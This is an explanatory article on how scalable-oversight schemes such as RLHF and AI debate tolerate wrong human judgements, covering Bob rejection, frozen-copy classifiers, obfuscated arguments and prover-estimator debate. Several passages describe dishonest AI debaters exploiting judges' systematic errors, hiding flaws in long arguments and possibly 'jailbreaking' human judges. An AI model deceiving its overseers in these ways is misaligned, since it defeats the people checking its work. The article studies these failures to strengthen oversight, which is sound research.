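# Error Tolerance in Human Feedback for Overseeing AI Systems

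## What counts as an error in human feedback?

Human feedback consists of people's judgements of an AI system's outputs, which developers use to train or check the system. For example, a rater picks the better of two answers to a question, or an auditor approves or rejects code written by a model. Some of these judgements are wrong, and usually nobody knows which. Error tolerance is the ability of an oversight scheme to give safe results despite these errors. Much of the theory concerns debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person picks the winner.

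### From preferences to a reward

Developers commonly turn judgements into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach simulated robots and Atari-playing programs tasks without showing them a score. People watched pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and said which they preferred, typically within three to five seconds. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. If it gives the two clips total rewards r₁ and r₂, it puts the chance that a person prefers the first at

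exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)),

and training adjusts the rewards until these chances fit the recorded choices. The program then practised by trial and error, with the reward model in the place of the human. People had to comment on less than 1% of what it did.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Forty contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate, then ranked its outputs. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings and used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards outputs that scored well. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The paper states that this training fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the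 researchers themselves. The reward model could therefore also learn the mistakes that group tended to make.

All this assumes that the rater can tell the better answer from the worse. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so every passage matters, yet no developer can pay experts to read a whole contract closely for a single training label. Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise work they could not judge reliably or affordably on their own. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the common idea as reducing hard questions to easier ones that people can judge reliably.

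The simplest method is to give the rater an assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) let people chat with an unreliable language model while answering two sets of hard questions. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they had without it.

### Alice, Bob and the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a more structured method. Two AI systems, Alice and Bob, each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. Only one system can win, and training rewards each for winning. For example, when asked where the judge should go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that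 an expedited one takes two weeks. The judge considers only the one line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, rather than every consideration for and against Bali.

This can greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers are below a billion. She states the count for each half of the range, and Bob says which half she has wrong. She then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After about thirty splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime. Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it, and Irving gives them the same roles in his later work on human error.

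Irving and colleagues base their debate scheme on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that only experiment can settle whether this holds in a given setting. In their first experiment, the judge was a small neural network that had to recognise handwritten digits from six visible pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them. This is encouraging, but the debaters could not misreport the pixels, and the judge, unlike a human judge, had no opinions they could flatter.

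In the primes example, suppose the judge wrongly believes that 91, which is 7 × 13, is prime. Alice gives the correct total for the billion numbers. Bob keeps disputing whichever half contains 91 until only 91 is left. Alice says it is not prime, the judge disagrees, and she loses because of the judge's mistake about that one number, even though her total was correct.

### Errors and disagreements

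The judge is wrong about 91 because there is a fact about 91. Most human feedback concerns less clear-cut questions, where an error is harder to define. AISI's agenda assumes that each output has an "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even where nobody can discern it immediately. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives a fuller account of what this could mean, namely the answer a person would give after someone had pointed out their biases, with all the world's knowledge available and as much time to think as they liked. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. An error is then a departure from that answer, whether or not anyone knows it today.

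Irving and Askell also expect people to keep disagreeing at reflective equilibrium, because their values differ. Such disagreement is not error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook treatment, gives the example of one user who likes a detailed answer and another who finds it too verbose. Raters do make an error when they misread the instructions or click the wrong button.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure annotation error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases, or roughly seven or eight of every hundred examples in the datasets. This figure leaves out mistakes that every rater made, since those produce no disagreement, so it is not an estimate of the overall error rate.

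Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or make one up from the wording. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater had no opinion, it is hard to say that the label misreports it. AISI's assumption avoids this problem because it makes the right answer depend on the output, not on the rater's opinion, so even a random answer can be wrong. That seems right for "does this proof contain a gap?" but much less clearly so for "is this reply offensive?", and error rates for questions like the second need more caution.

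### The human oracle

To reason about protocols mathematically, theorists replace the judge with an oracle, a black box that returns an answer to each question put to it. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, writes the human oracle as

H : X → ΔY,

where X is the set of questions, Y the set of answers and ΔY the set of probability distributions over answers. So H assigns each question a spread of possible answers, and asking a person means drawing one of them. The same person may answer differently tomorrow.

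The oracle's true error rate, e, is the share of questions that the human judges actually get wrong, which depends on the people and the questions. The error tolerance, ε, is the share of wrong answers that designers build a protocol to withstand. Designers choose ε, and changing it has no effect on e. A larger ε is more cautious, but it means fewer arguments survive scrutiny. Irving's protocol, which lets Bob overrule a limited share of the oracle's answers, guarantees safety only if e is no larger than ε.

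Neither number is meaningful unless we know which questions it covers. For example, the same digit-reading network was wrong 40.6% of the time when it judged from random pixels and 11.1% of the time when it judged from pixels that debaters had picked. The debaters' choices reduced errors in this case, but they aren't guaranteed to do so in others.

### Random and systematic error

An inattentive judge might have a one-in-five chance of making a careless mistake on any question, while a misinformed judge might never be careless but hold false beliefs about a fifth of the questions. Both would score about 80% on a test, but their errors have very different consequences for oversight.

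Put five inattentive judges on a panel, have them answer independently, and take the majority. The panel is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94.

Random errors vary between askings or between judges. If judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, adding more of them can bring the accuracy of their majority vote as close to 100% as desired. Systematic errors go the same way every time, so adding judges doesn't help. If one misinformed judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of five or five hundred judges with the same false beliefs is also right 80% of the time. Irving concludes that repeated sampling can overcome noise in human judgment, but a protocol has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error.

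Adding judges to a panel can make its verdicts worse. Irving and Askell note that Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result behind the panel calculation, also implies that larger panels are less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge is right only 40% of the time on a tricky class of questions, a majority vote of five judges is right about 32% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 about 2%. A second panel of 101 would almost always return the same wrong verdict, and the agreement would look like confirmation.

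Christiano and colleagues built error into their reward model by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds at random. With enough comparisons, random errors like these average out. But if raters consistently favor long answers, or fluent wrong ones, the reward model can't distinguish that bias from a real preference, and learns it as part of the target.

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people can share mistakes when they supervise AI. Participants checked an AI system's answers by searching online and became more confident in them, even when they were incorrect. The conclusions are limited to the simple protocols tested, but the finding is uncomfortable because looking answers up is the obvious advice to give a rater. If checking moves most people in the same direction, adding more people who check will not help much.

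Small errors also add up. If a conclusion depends on 100 independent judgements all being right, and each is 99% reliable, the chance that it holds up is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% would require each judgement to fail less than once in about 1,900 times. If the errors are random, taking the majority vote of five judges on each judgement raises the chance to about 99.9%. But if the judges are all wrong about the same 1% of judgements, the vote leaves it at 37%.

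This arithmetic still applies to debate, even though the human rules on only one disputed step out of 100, because a dishonest Bob chooses which step to dispute. He needs only one step that the judge would get wrong, and on these numbers, 63% of sound 100-step arguments contain at least one.

### Why human supervision errs

AISI's agenda treats systematic error as the central difficulty and lists several sources: idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots. It also assumes, as background, that raters lack expertise and that the model knows more about the task than they do.

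These sources of error behave differently when there are several raters. An idiosyncratic prior causes systematic error in one rater, but across many raters with different priors the errors are closer to random, so pooling their answers, which AISI lists among the things to test, ought to help. Pooling helps less with cognitive biases because people share them. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, mentions anchoring, where an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it, and satisficing, where people stop looking once an option seems good enough. Errors of attention can be random or systematic. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work distort labels systematically. Raters who tire at different times would produce something like random error, but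 if they all worked the same long shift with the hard items at the end, they would make errors on the same items. AISI describes a related problem for auditors, who find it hard to stay alert for the rare bad item when nearly everything they see is fine.

Missing expertise is perhaps the hardest kind of error to fix by collecting more judgments. AISI gives the example of a judge who cannot tell from reading a program whether it will run. Irving and Askell encountered a mild form of this problem when they staged an informal debate on theoretical computer science. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions.

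AISI researchers and a co-author widened the account in May 2026. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, observe that human judgements enter at every stage, from the choice of training data to the oversight of AI agents at work. They name five bottlenecks:

- judgements that are biased and shift with the context
- values that differ between people and stay in dispute
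- too little attention, and too little throughput, for the amount of work to be checked
- weak counterfactual reasoning, that is, trouble working out what would have happened otherwise
- checks that call for more expertise than the supervisor has

Four of the five items are errors as defined above. The exception is contested values, which no choice of ε will settle. Throughput is a limit even for a perfect judge, who has only so many hours. Counterfactual reasoning, which the earlier agenda did not include, is needed to judge whether an AI agent's plan was good, because the supervisor has to compare it with plans that nobody carried out.

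Some tasks involve several of these bottlenecks at once. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, uses "fuzzy tasks" to mean tasks that have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. It argues that research on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend, involves many such tasks.

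## How can oversight work when some human answers are wrong and nobody knows which?

Majority voting among judges can correct one judge's careless mistake, but not a false belief that all of them share. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving proposes a way to tolerate such beliefs without identifying them. Designers assume a limit on how many errors H, the human oracle, makes. They then change the rules of debate so that a claim wins only if it would survive that many errors, wherever they occur.

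### A procedure too expensive to run

Theories of debate start from a procedure, M, that would answer a question safely but is too large to run in full. M is typically a tree. It splits a question into smaller ones, splits those again, asks a person the smallest ones, and combines the answers on the way back up. If every question splits into ten and the tree is six levels deep, a person has to answer a million questions. Debate is a way to get M's answer without running all of M, because the two debaters, Alice and Bob, follow only the branch they disagree about.

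Debate can therefore be no safer than the procedure it abbreviates. Theorists write M(H) for a procedure M run on the answers of a human H, and they need M(H) to be safe. Irving points out that this requires M itself to cope with H's systematic errors as well as the random ones. For example, a judge who believes that 91 is prime may still know that 7 × 13 is 91, so a procedure that asks about the product avoids the mistake. But someone has to design M to ask about products without knowing that 91 is a number the judge gets wrong.

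More realistically, designers start with a weaker procedure, N. N(H) would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but in practice H makes too many errors. For instance, N would not correct the confirmation bias that Recchia and colleagues describe, so its conclusion would be biased too.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct. Under that convention, a protocol needs no defence against wrong human answers. Irving drops the convention. To repair N, he can either change the debate protocol or build a sturdier M out of N and run the old protocol on M. Both approaches require an assumption about how wrong H can be.

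### Few errors, in unknown places

Irving calls his candidate G. It states that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ:

Pr[H is wrong about x] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

In other words, the true error rate e, measured against μ, is at most the tolerance ε. Since H can answer the same question differently on different days, it makes sense to count H as wrong about x when H's usual answer is wrong.

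G limits how many of H's answers can be wrong, but not which ones. With 100 equally weighted questions and an ε of 3%, H can be wrong about any three, and there are 161,700 possible sets of three. A protocol that relies on G has to be safe for all of them, including the one a liar would choose.

When it is known where errors occur, Irving hopes to deal with them by other means. For example, if judges do badly at the end of a ten-hour shift, their employer can shorten the shift. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the post, goes much further, arguing that oversight needs a far richer theory of human error, one that covers illness, stress, manipulation, individual skill and the difficulty of the task, and that AI systems should learn this structure and compensate for it. He is right that G throws such information away. But a detailed theory has to be right about each cause of error, and the errors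 that matter most here are those nobody has thought of. G only has to be right about the total. A commenter on the research agenda of UK AISI's Alignment Team asked which errors wouldn't count as systematic in a sufficiently detailed model of people. G doesn't require sorting errors this way, because an error that survives repeated asking counts the same whatever caused it.

Zhang and colleagues instead model a person who questions a single AI system about a claim and accepts the claim after enough successful checks. Anyone applying the model has to supply limits on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. For example, if someone picks one of a conference schedule's J requirements at random and checks it correctly, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J. These limits have to hold in every round, whatever happened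 earlier in the conversation. G is a weaker assumption in this respect because it allows questions that people always get wrong, even ones that a debater can find and exploit, provided that they carry little weight in μ.

Irving wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, useful to theorists and testable by experiment. But Wei Dai, another commenter, doubts that anyone can check G when the correct answers aren't known.

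### Bob may rewrite some of the answers

To make use of G, Irving gives Bob a new power, which he calls Bob rejection. Bob picks a classifier R, a rule that marks every possible question with a 0 or a 1. Whenever the debate puts a question marked 1 to the human, Bob can replace the answer with any answer he likes. In return, R may mark only a small share of questions:

Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

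Suppose Alice is defending a false claim and relies on human errors to get it accepted. Under G, these errors make up at most an ε-fraction of μ, so Bob can mark exactly those questions and supply the right answers. The debate then runs as though H had made no errors, and in that case N is safe. The designers don't need to know where the errors are, but Bob does, so Irving states the result for debaters with unlimited computing power.

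Bob can also abuse this power when Alice's claim is true, by marking questions that H answered correctly and putting in wrong answers. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up however Bob uses his allowed rewrites.

If a claim depends on 100 human answers, μ weights them equally, and ε is 3%, then Bob can rewrite three answers. When the claim is a proof with 100 steps that must all be right, he needs to rewrite only one to make Alice lose. When the claim is that a strict majority of 100 studies support some conclusion, Alice wins if H approves 54 of them, because Bob can bring the count down only to 51. If H approves 53, Bob can reduce the count to 50, which is not a strict majority, and Alice loses.

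| What Alice's claim needs | Answers in her favour | After Bob's three rewrites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 answers | 100 | 97 | Alice loses |
| A strict majority | 53 | 50 | Alice loses |
| A strict majority | 54 | 51 | Alice wins |

The threshold should be 54 approvals because, under G, at most three of H's approvals are mistakes. If H approves 54 studies, at least 51 of them support the conclusion. With only 53 approvals, the real number could be 50 and the claim could be false.

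An honest Alice needs a larger margin than these figures suggest, because H can make mistakes that hurt her. Suppose 56 studies support the conclusion and H wrongly rejects three, leaving 53 approvals. Bob has no reason to correct mistakes that help him, so he uses his three rewrites on approved studies, and the true claim fails. With three possible human errors and three rewrites, Alice can be sure of winning only if at least 57 studies support her. The rule protects people from accepting false claims, but it makes true ones harder to establish. It also doesn't help the Alice who gave the correct number of primes and lost because her judge thought 91 was prime.

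Alice's failure to establish a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. In a reply to comments on the agenda, UK AISI's team describes the aim as a protocol that detects whether the result could flip depending on which ε-fraction of the human answers is wrong and, if so, reports uncertainty. "Uncertain" is a fair result for a literature review that comes out at 53 to 47 when three of the answers may be wrong.

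Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) defend the same restriction with a similar case in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. If Alice says 50 of 99 papers support her claim, one misjudged paper is enough to overturn it. The researchers think people should be very suspicious of an argument that depends on fuzzy human judgements if changing one of them changes the conclusion. If 66 of the 99 papers support her, Bob must change 17 judgements to overturn the claim, so it survives any ε up to 17%. Arguments like this second one are stable, and theorems about stability describe which arguments debate can handle.

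### A frozen copy of Bob

Bob can't write his classifier down, because it has to cover every question the human might be asked. Even if each question takes only 100 bits to write, the full list has about 10³⁰ entries. He also can't be allowed to decide on each question as it comes up. A debate may include only one question to the human, and Bob would reject it. Nobody could tell whether he was following a rule that rejects 3% of questions or one that rejects all of them.

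Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, an earlier debate rule under which a debater can question a past copy of the opponent. The copy can't adjust its answers to suit whatever the opponent has said since. The protocol has four steps:

1. The debaters receive the question, x.
2. The people running the debate save a snapshot of Bob's internal state. Irving calls this frozen copy Cliff. He serves as the classifier, because anyone can ask him whether he would reject a given question.
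3. They draw questions from μ and put them to Cliff, to verify that he doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. When they reach a question for the human, Cliff gives his verdict, and if he rejects the question, Bob can set the answer.

Cliff goes back to the same saved state before each question, so he can't remember which questions he has already rejected, notice that the test is over, or change his policy halfway through. Alice and Bob both continue from Cliff's state, so each knows what he will do.

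The test in step 3 takes little effort. Suppose that ε is 3% and the testers want to tell a Cliff who rejects 2% of questions from one who rejects 4%. Out of 400 questions, the first would reject about 8 and the second about 16. If the testers fail any Cliff who rejects 12 or more, they wrongly fail the 2% version about 11% of the time and wrongly pass the 4% version about 12% of the time. With 1,600 questions and a suitable cut-off, both risks fall to around 1%. Smaller tolerances require more questions, and telling 0.02% from 0.04% as reliably as in the first test takes 40,000. The testers must be able to draw questions from μ, but they don't need human answers, because they only count how often Cliff would reject a question, whether or not he would be right.

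This test shows that Bob is keeping to his limit but provides no evidence that H is keeping to its own, so G remains an assumption even when Cliff passes.

Irving acknowledges that the main weakness of the construction is how much Cliff has to work out in advance. Alice chooses her argument after the snapshot and can predict Cliff's verdicts, so if her claim is false, she will look for a line of argument that relies on human errors he failed to mark. An honest Bob would have to work out, before the debate begins, where H is wrong on every line she might take. Irving suggests that it may be possible to build Cliff up gradually as the debate moves down the tree, but he doesn't know how. Different branches can put the same questions to the human, so a rejection in one branch also affects the others, which makes it hard to give each branch its own share of the allowance.

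Irving also leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited computing power, as all real AI systems do. A limited Bob can mark only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently. He could mark every question about compound interest, but he might not be able to mark thousands of unrelated questions that people get wrong. If human errors are scattered like that, he can't cover them all. Limited computing power also constrains Alice, who has to find the errors before she can exploit them on purpose, though she might still hit one by luck. Irving's intuition is that something meaningful can still be proved, but he says he isn't confident.

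UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems the institute would like others to work on, treats this question as unsolved. One problem concerns prover-estimator debate, a later protocol for debaters with limited computing power. The task is to design a version in which one of the AI systems can block questions that exploit systematic human bias.

### Which questions count?

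Both G and the limit on Bob are shares of μ, which so far could be any distribution. In the example of the studies, μ consisted of the 100 answers that mattered to Alice's claim, a choice that favored her. Irving considers two candidates for μ: the natural distribution, made up of the questions people ordinarily receive, and the induced distribution, made up of the questions that debaters cause the human to receive once they have trained to play well.

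Ordinary questions and the questions that trained debaters send to people may have very little in common. Suppose that people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, and that 90% of the questions debaters send them come from that 1%. G holds for the natural distribution with an ε of 3%, but the human gives wrong answers in 90% of debates. Irving concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions is not enough for safety.

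Under Bob rejection, an honest Bob with enough computing power can mark that whole 1% and correct every answer in it, so false claims still fail. But a dishonest Bob has the same allowance, so he can rewrite the answers that decide nine debates in ten and make true claims fail too. A tolerance that looks strict on ordinary questions can be so loose on the questions debaters ask that Alice can establish almost nothing.

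There is reason to expect the two distributions to differ. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. UK AISI's agenda mentions that there may be reliable ways to "jailbreak" human judges, as there are with language models. If questions that do this exist, they are rare in ordinary life and useful to a debater.

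The induced distribution has the practical advantage that designers can always find out what it is, by running the trained debaters and recording what reaches the human. They can then draw from those records to test Cliff. They don't necessarily know the natural distribution, since nobody keeps a list of all the questions that people ordinarily receive. But G is much easier to believe about ordinary questions than about questions that two AI systems have selected while trying to win. Irving notes that G is an assumption in both cases.

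### The halting-oracle objection

In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai questions the choice of μ. He replaces the human with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly answers whether a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer program) will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular machine, T, stops, and μ gives equal weight to every machine. The answers with any bearing on T concern only a tiny fraction of all possible machines, so Bob can change all of those answers and stay within his limit. Alice can then win only if she could have proved what T does without the oracle's help.

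With a million equally weighted machines and an ε of 3%, Bob may rewrite 30,000 answers. If 100 answers bear on T, he can rewrite all of them. The rule therefore destroys almost everything the oracle could have contributed, even though the oracle never makes a mistake. The same thing could happen with people. A claim about the fatigue life of one alloy rests on answers to a negligible share of the questions people ordinarily receive, so Bob can rewrite them all.

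Dai asks whether Bob picks his classifier after he has seen the question under debate, because the objection depends on it. In the protocol with Cliff he does, since the debaters receive x in the first step and the snapshot comes in the second. Taking the snapshot earlier would stop Bob from aiming his rejections at T, but Cliff would then have to anticipate human errors on every subject at once, which is already hard for a single question. Bob would also have to decide which debates to use his allowance on, and training would push him towards the rejections that win most often, which may not be the ones that correct human errors.

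Irving's reply to Dai takes up a different question from the same comment, how to choose ε, and leaves the halting-oracle objection open.

The induced distribution counts only questions that come up in debates, so whether it works depends on which debates go into it. Suppose designers pool the questions from 10,000 debates on different subjects, and each debate uses 100 human answers that no other debate uses. The pool then holds a million answers. Those that bear on Alice's claim are again 0.01% of it, and Bob can again rewrite them all. Pooling helps only where many debates depend on the same answers, because those answers then have more weight in the distribution.

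The objection no longer applies if μ covers only the questions that bear on the claim under debate. Bob can then rewrite three of 100 answers, as in the example of the studies, and Alice still wins with 54 approvals. If μ contains n equally weighted questions and Bob needs k rewrites to overturn the claim, Alice is safe only if k is greater than εn. With 54 approvals, k is 4. If μ covers 2,000 questions from the whole field, an ε of 3% allows Bob 60 rewrites, and Alice wins only if ε is below 0.2%. Her margin must exceed the number of errors the designers allow for across all of μ, including errors unrelated to her claim.

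Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, count errors in nearly this way. They call a computation ε-robust if changing at most an ε-fraction of the answers it consults on a given input never changes its output. If a wrong answer changes which questions come next, their definition lets the later questions change and counts only the answers that someone altered. When a computation is ε-robust, a single AI system can commit to a record of the human's answers, and a checker can verify the record with a number of spot checks proportional to 1/ε. If more than 3% of the record were false, for example, 100 random checks would miss all the false entries less than 5% of the time. Their way of counting errors responds to Dai, but their protocol doesn't replace Bob, because a spot check consists of asking the human again. It can expose an AI system that misreports what people would answer,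 but not people who are wrong.

Counting claim by claim requires G to hold claim by claim as well. Suppose that H is wrong on 0.3% of the answers in a large pool of debates, each with the same number of answers. That is a tenth of the error rate that an ε of 3% allows, but up to one debate in ten could still have an error rate of 3% or more. The average would also be 0.3% if H were wrong on 20% of answers in 1.5% of debates and on none elsewhere. Errors probably cluster like this, because one misconception can lead to errors in every answer that involves it. Adding judges may not help, since, as UK AISI notes, judges' biases are highly correlated. On subjects where people share a misconception, Bob would need to correct more than 3% of the answers, and a false claim could get through.

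Designers therefore face a trade-off in choosing μ. A broad μ makes G more plausible, but lets Bob wipe out the evidence for almost any claim. A narrow μ lets Alice win with good evidence, but G is then likely to be false for some claims, and nobody knows which. Li and colleagues prove that however designers distribute the weight, a fragile argument always has some set of answers with little total weight that would flip it. When a claim needs all 100 answers, at least one of them must carry 1% of the weight or less, so an ε of 1% is enough for Bob to defeat the claim under any μ.

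## Which arguments survive wrong answers, and what does checking them cost?

Claims that depend on every answer being right are a problem even when the human makes no mistakes. If Alice hides one false step among a great many true ones, Bob may not be able to find it and show it to the human. Two recent protocols therefore allow only arguments whose conclusions still hold if a few steps are false.

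### Flaws that neither debater can find

Debaters split a claim into sub-claims because they often can't write out the whole argument. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an AI system may reach an answer by a short computation but be unable to produce the human-readable version because it is far too long. Splitting worked for the count of primes below a billion because Bob knew the right count for each half and could always point to one that was wrong.

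An honest debater often can't say which step of a false argument is wrong. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built to be hard to factor, is prime. She and Bob, the honest debater, both know from quick tests that it isn't. Alice picks some number X and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these statements is false, but Bob could reliably say which only if he could factor the number. If he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose in the same way, and the human judge almost certainly ends up looking at a small range that really does contain no factor.

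An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as a dishonest one, because it may also be long and a single error might invalidate it. A dishonest Bob can then say that it contains a mistake but he doesn't know where, which is exactly what an honest Bob says about RSA-2048. If the judge checks a few steps, they are all correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

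Barnes and Christiano don't expect the RSA trick to fool anyone, since Bob could explain that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard. They worry more about the physics problems they used in trials with human debaters, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied. To build one, a debater picks a sub-claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it were wrong, argues for it, and repeats the process. An expert opponent may sense that something is off, but that sense comes from long experience with physics problems and is hard to turn into an argument that a layperson can check.

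The honest arguments in these trials were also hard to judge. One had about 30 parts when less than half of it was written out, and the largest disagreement among its final claims was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable. They conclude that debate can be trusted with two kinds of argument: those small enough that a random search would find a single flaw, and those robust enough that the conclusion is right unless there are many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

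### Asking Bob for odds

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim as before, and Bob, the estimator, gives odds for each combination of true and false sub-claims. Alice then picks a sub-claim whose odds she thinks are wrong and says whether they are too high or too low. Her score rises by the size of Bob's error if she has the direction right and falls by the same amount if she doesn't. Bob's score moves the opposite way. Each round also compares Bob's odds for the sub-claims with the odds he gave for the claim they came from, so he can't change his estimate unnoticed. In the last round, the human's answer replaces Bob's odds.

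Suppose Alice's false claim rests on ten steps, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This implies that the claim is certainly false, while each step has a 90% chance of being true. Alice can pick a step and say that 90% is too low. If the human then judges that step, she gains 0.1 if it is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. She gains nothing on average, so Bob can defeat the argument without finding its flaw.

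Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any Alice there is a Bob who limits her average gains in this way without needing much more computing power than she has. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not that training would produce him. The computing power Bob needs also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, because he has to give odds for every combination. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations, and 99 have about 6 × 10²⁹, so the theorem is only useful when Alice splits each claim into a handful of parts.

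A dishonest Bob can use the same odds against a true claim. Suppose Alice's claim needs all of its 100 steps to be correct, and they are. Bob can say that exactly one is false, without saying which, and give each step a 99% chance of being correct. Each estimate is off by only one percentage point, but he has declared a true claim certainly false. Alice can only point to these small errors, so she gets very little reward for exposing a completely wrong verdict.

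The protocol therefore needs Alice's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every δ, any random disturbance that changes each sub-claim's answer with a probability of at most δ changes the conclusion with a probability of at most ρδ. If an argument has 100 necessary steps, making one randomly chosen step false changes each step's answer with a probability of 1% and always changes the conclusion, so ρ must be at least 100. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found that an earlier version defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the definition given here.

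Debate can be safe without stable arguments, but it needs them to be useful. If Alice's argument is unstable, a false claim still fails on average, but so does a true one, and she then has to find another argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system defending a large piece of code. It can supply many overlapping tests, which together show that the code is probably sound even if any one test proves little. It usually isn't possible to add this kind of redundancy to a mathematical proof, so the researchers suggest that future protocols could require proofs that a computer can check and save debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

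### How easily does a conclusion flip?

Li and colleagues build a simpler protocol on the same condition, which turns out to be identical to a quantity from the theory of computation called fractional block sensitivity. They start from a fixed rule f that turns the answers to q sub-claims into an answer to the main claim, such as "true if most of them are true". Alice states an answer for each sub-claim. A sensitive block is any set B of sub-claims for which reversing all the stated answers in B would reverse the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the largest possible value of

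Σ w_B, summed over all sensitive blocks B,

where each weight w_B is at least 0 and, for every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1. It measures how many separate places a liar has to hide a fatal set of errors. If the blocks hardly overlap, as when any single false step is fatal, the total can be large.

The same number has a second definition, called the dual, which is more useful to Bob. Give each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and make the total as small as possible:

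ρ = min Σ tᵢ, where Σ tᵢ over the sub-claims in B is at least 1 for every sensitive block B.

These weights describe how Bob should divide his attention so that he misses no fatal set of errors. The maximum in the first definition equals the minimum in the second, by a standard theorem of linear programming.

When 66 of 99 papers support Alice's claim, 17 of those 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and ignores the other 33. The total weight, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues give 4, which is the exact value when two thirds of the papers support the claim and a sixth of all papers would have to change to overturn it. In general, if k sub-claims count equally in Alice's favour and m of them must be wrong to reverse the conclusion, ρ is k/m.

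| Alice's claim | False sub-claims needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 | about 4 |
| 54 of 100 studies support it | 4 | 13.5 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 | 50 |
| All n steps hold | 1 | n |

Chen and colleagues' robustness condition is similar to this one but stricter. If an argument is ε-robust, its ρ is at most 1/ε, because Bob can spread his attention evenly over all the answers. The claim with 54 studies stays true after any three changes out of 100, so this bound gives a ρ of at most 33. The true value of 13.5 is lower because Bob needn't look at the 46 studies that Alice already concedes.

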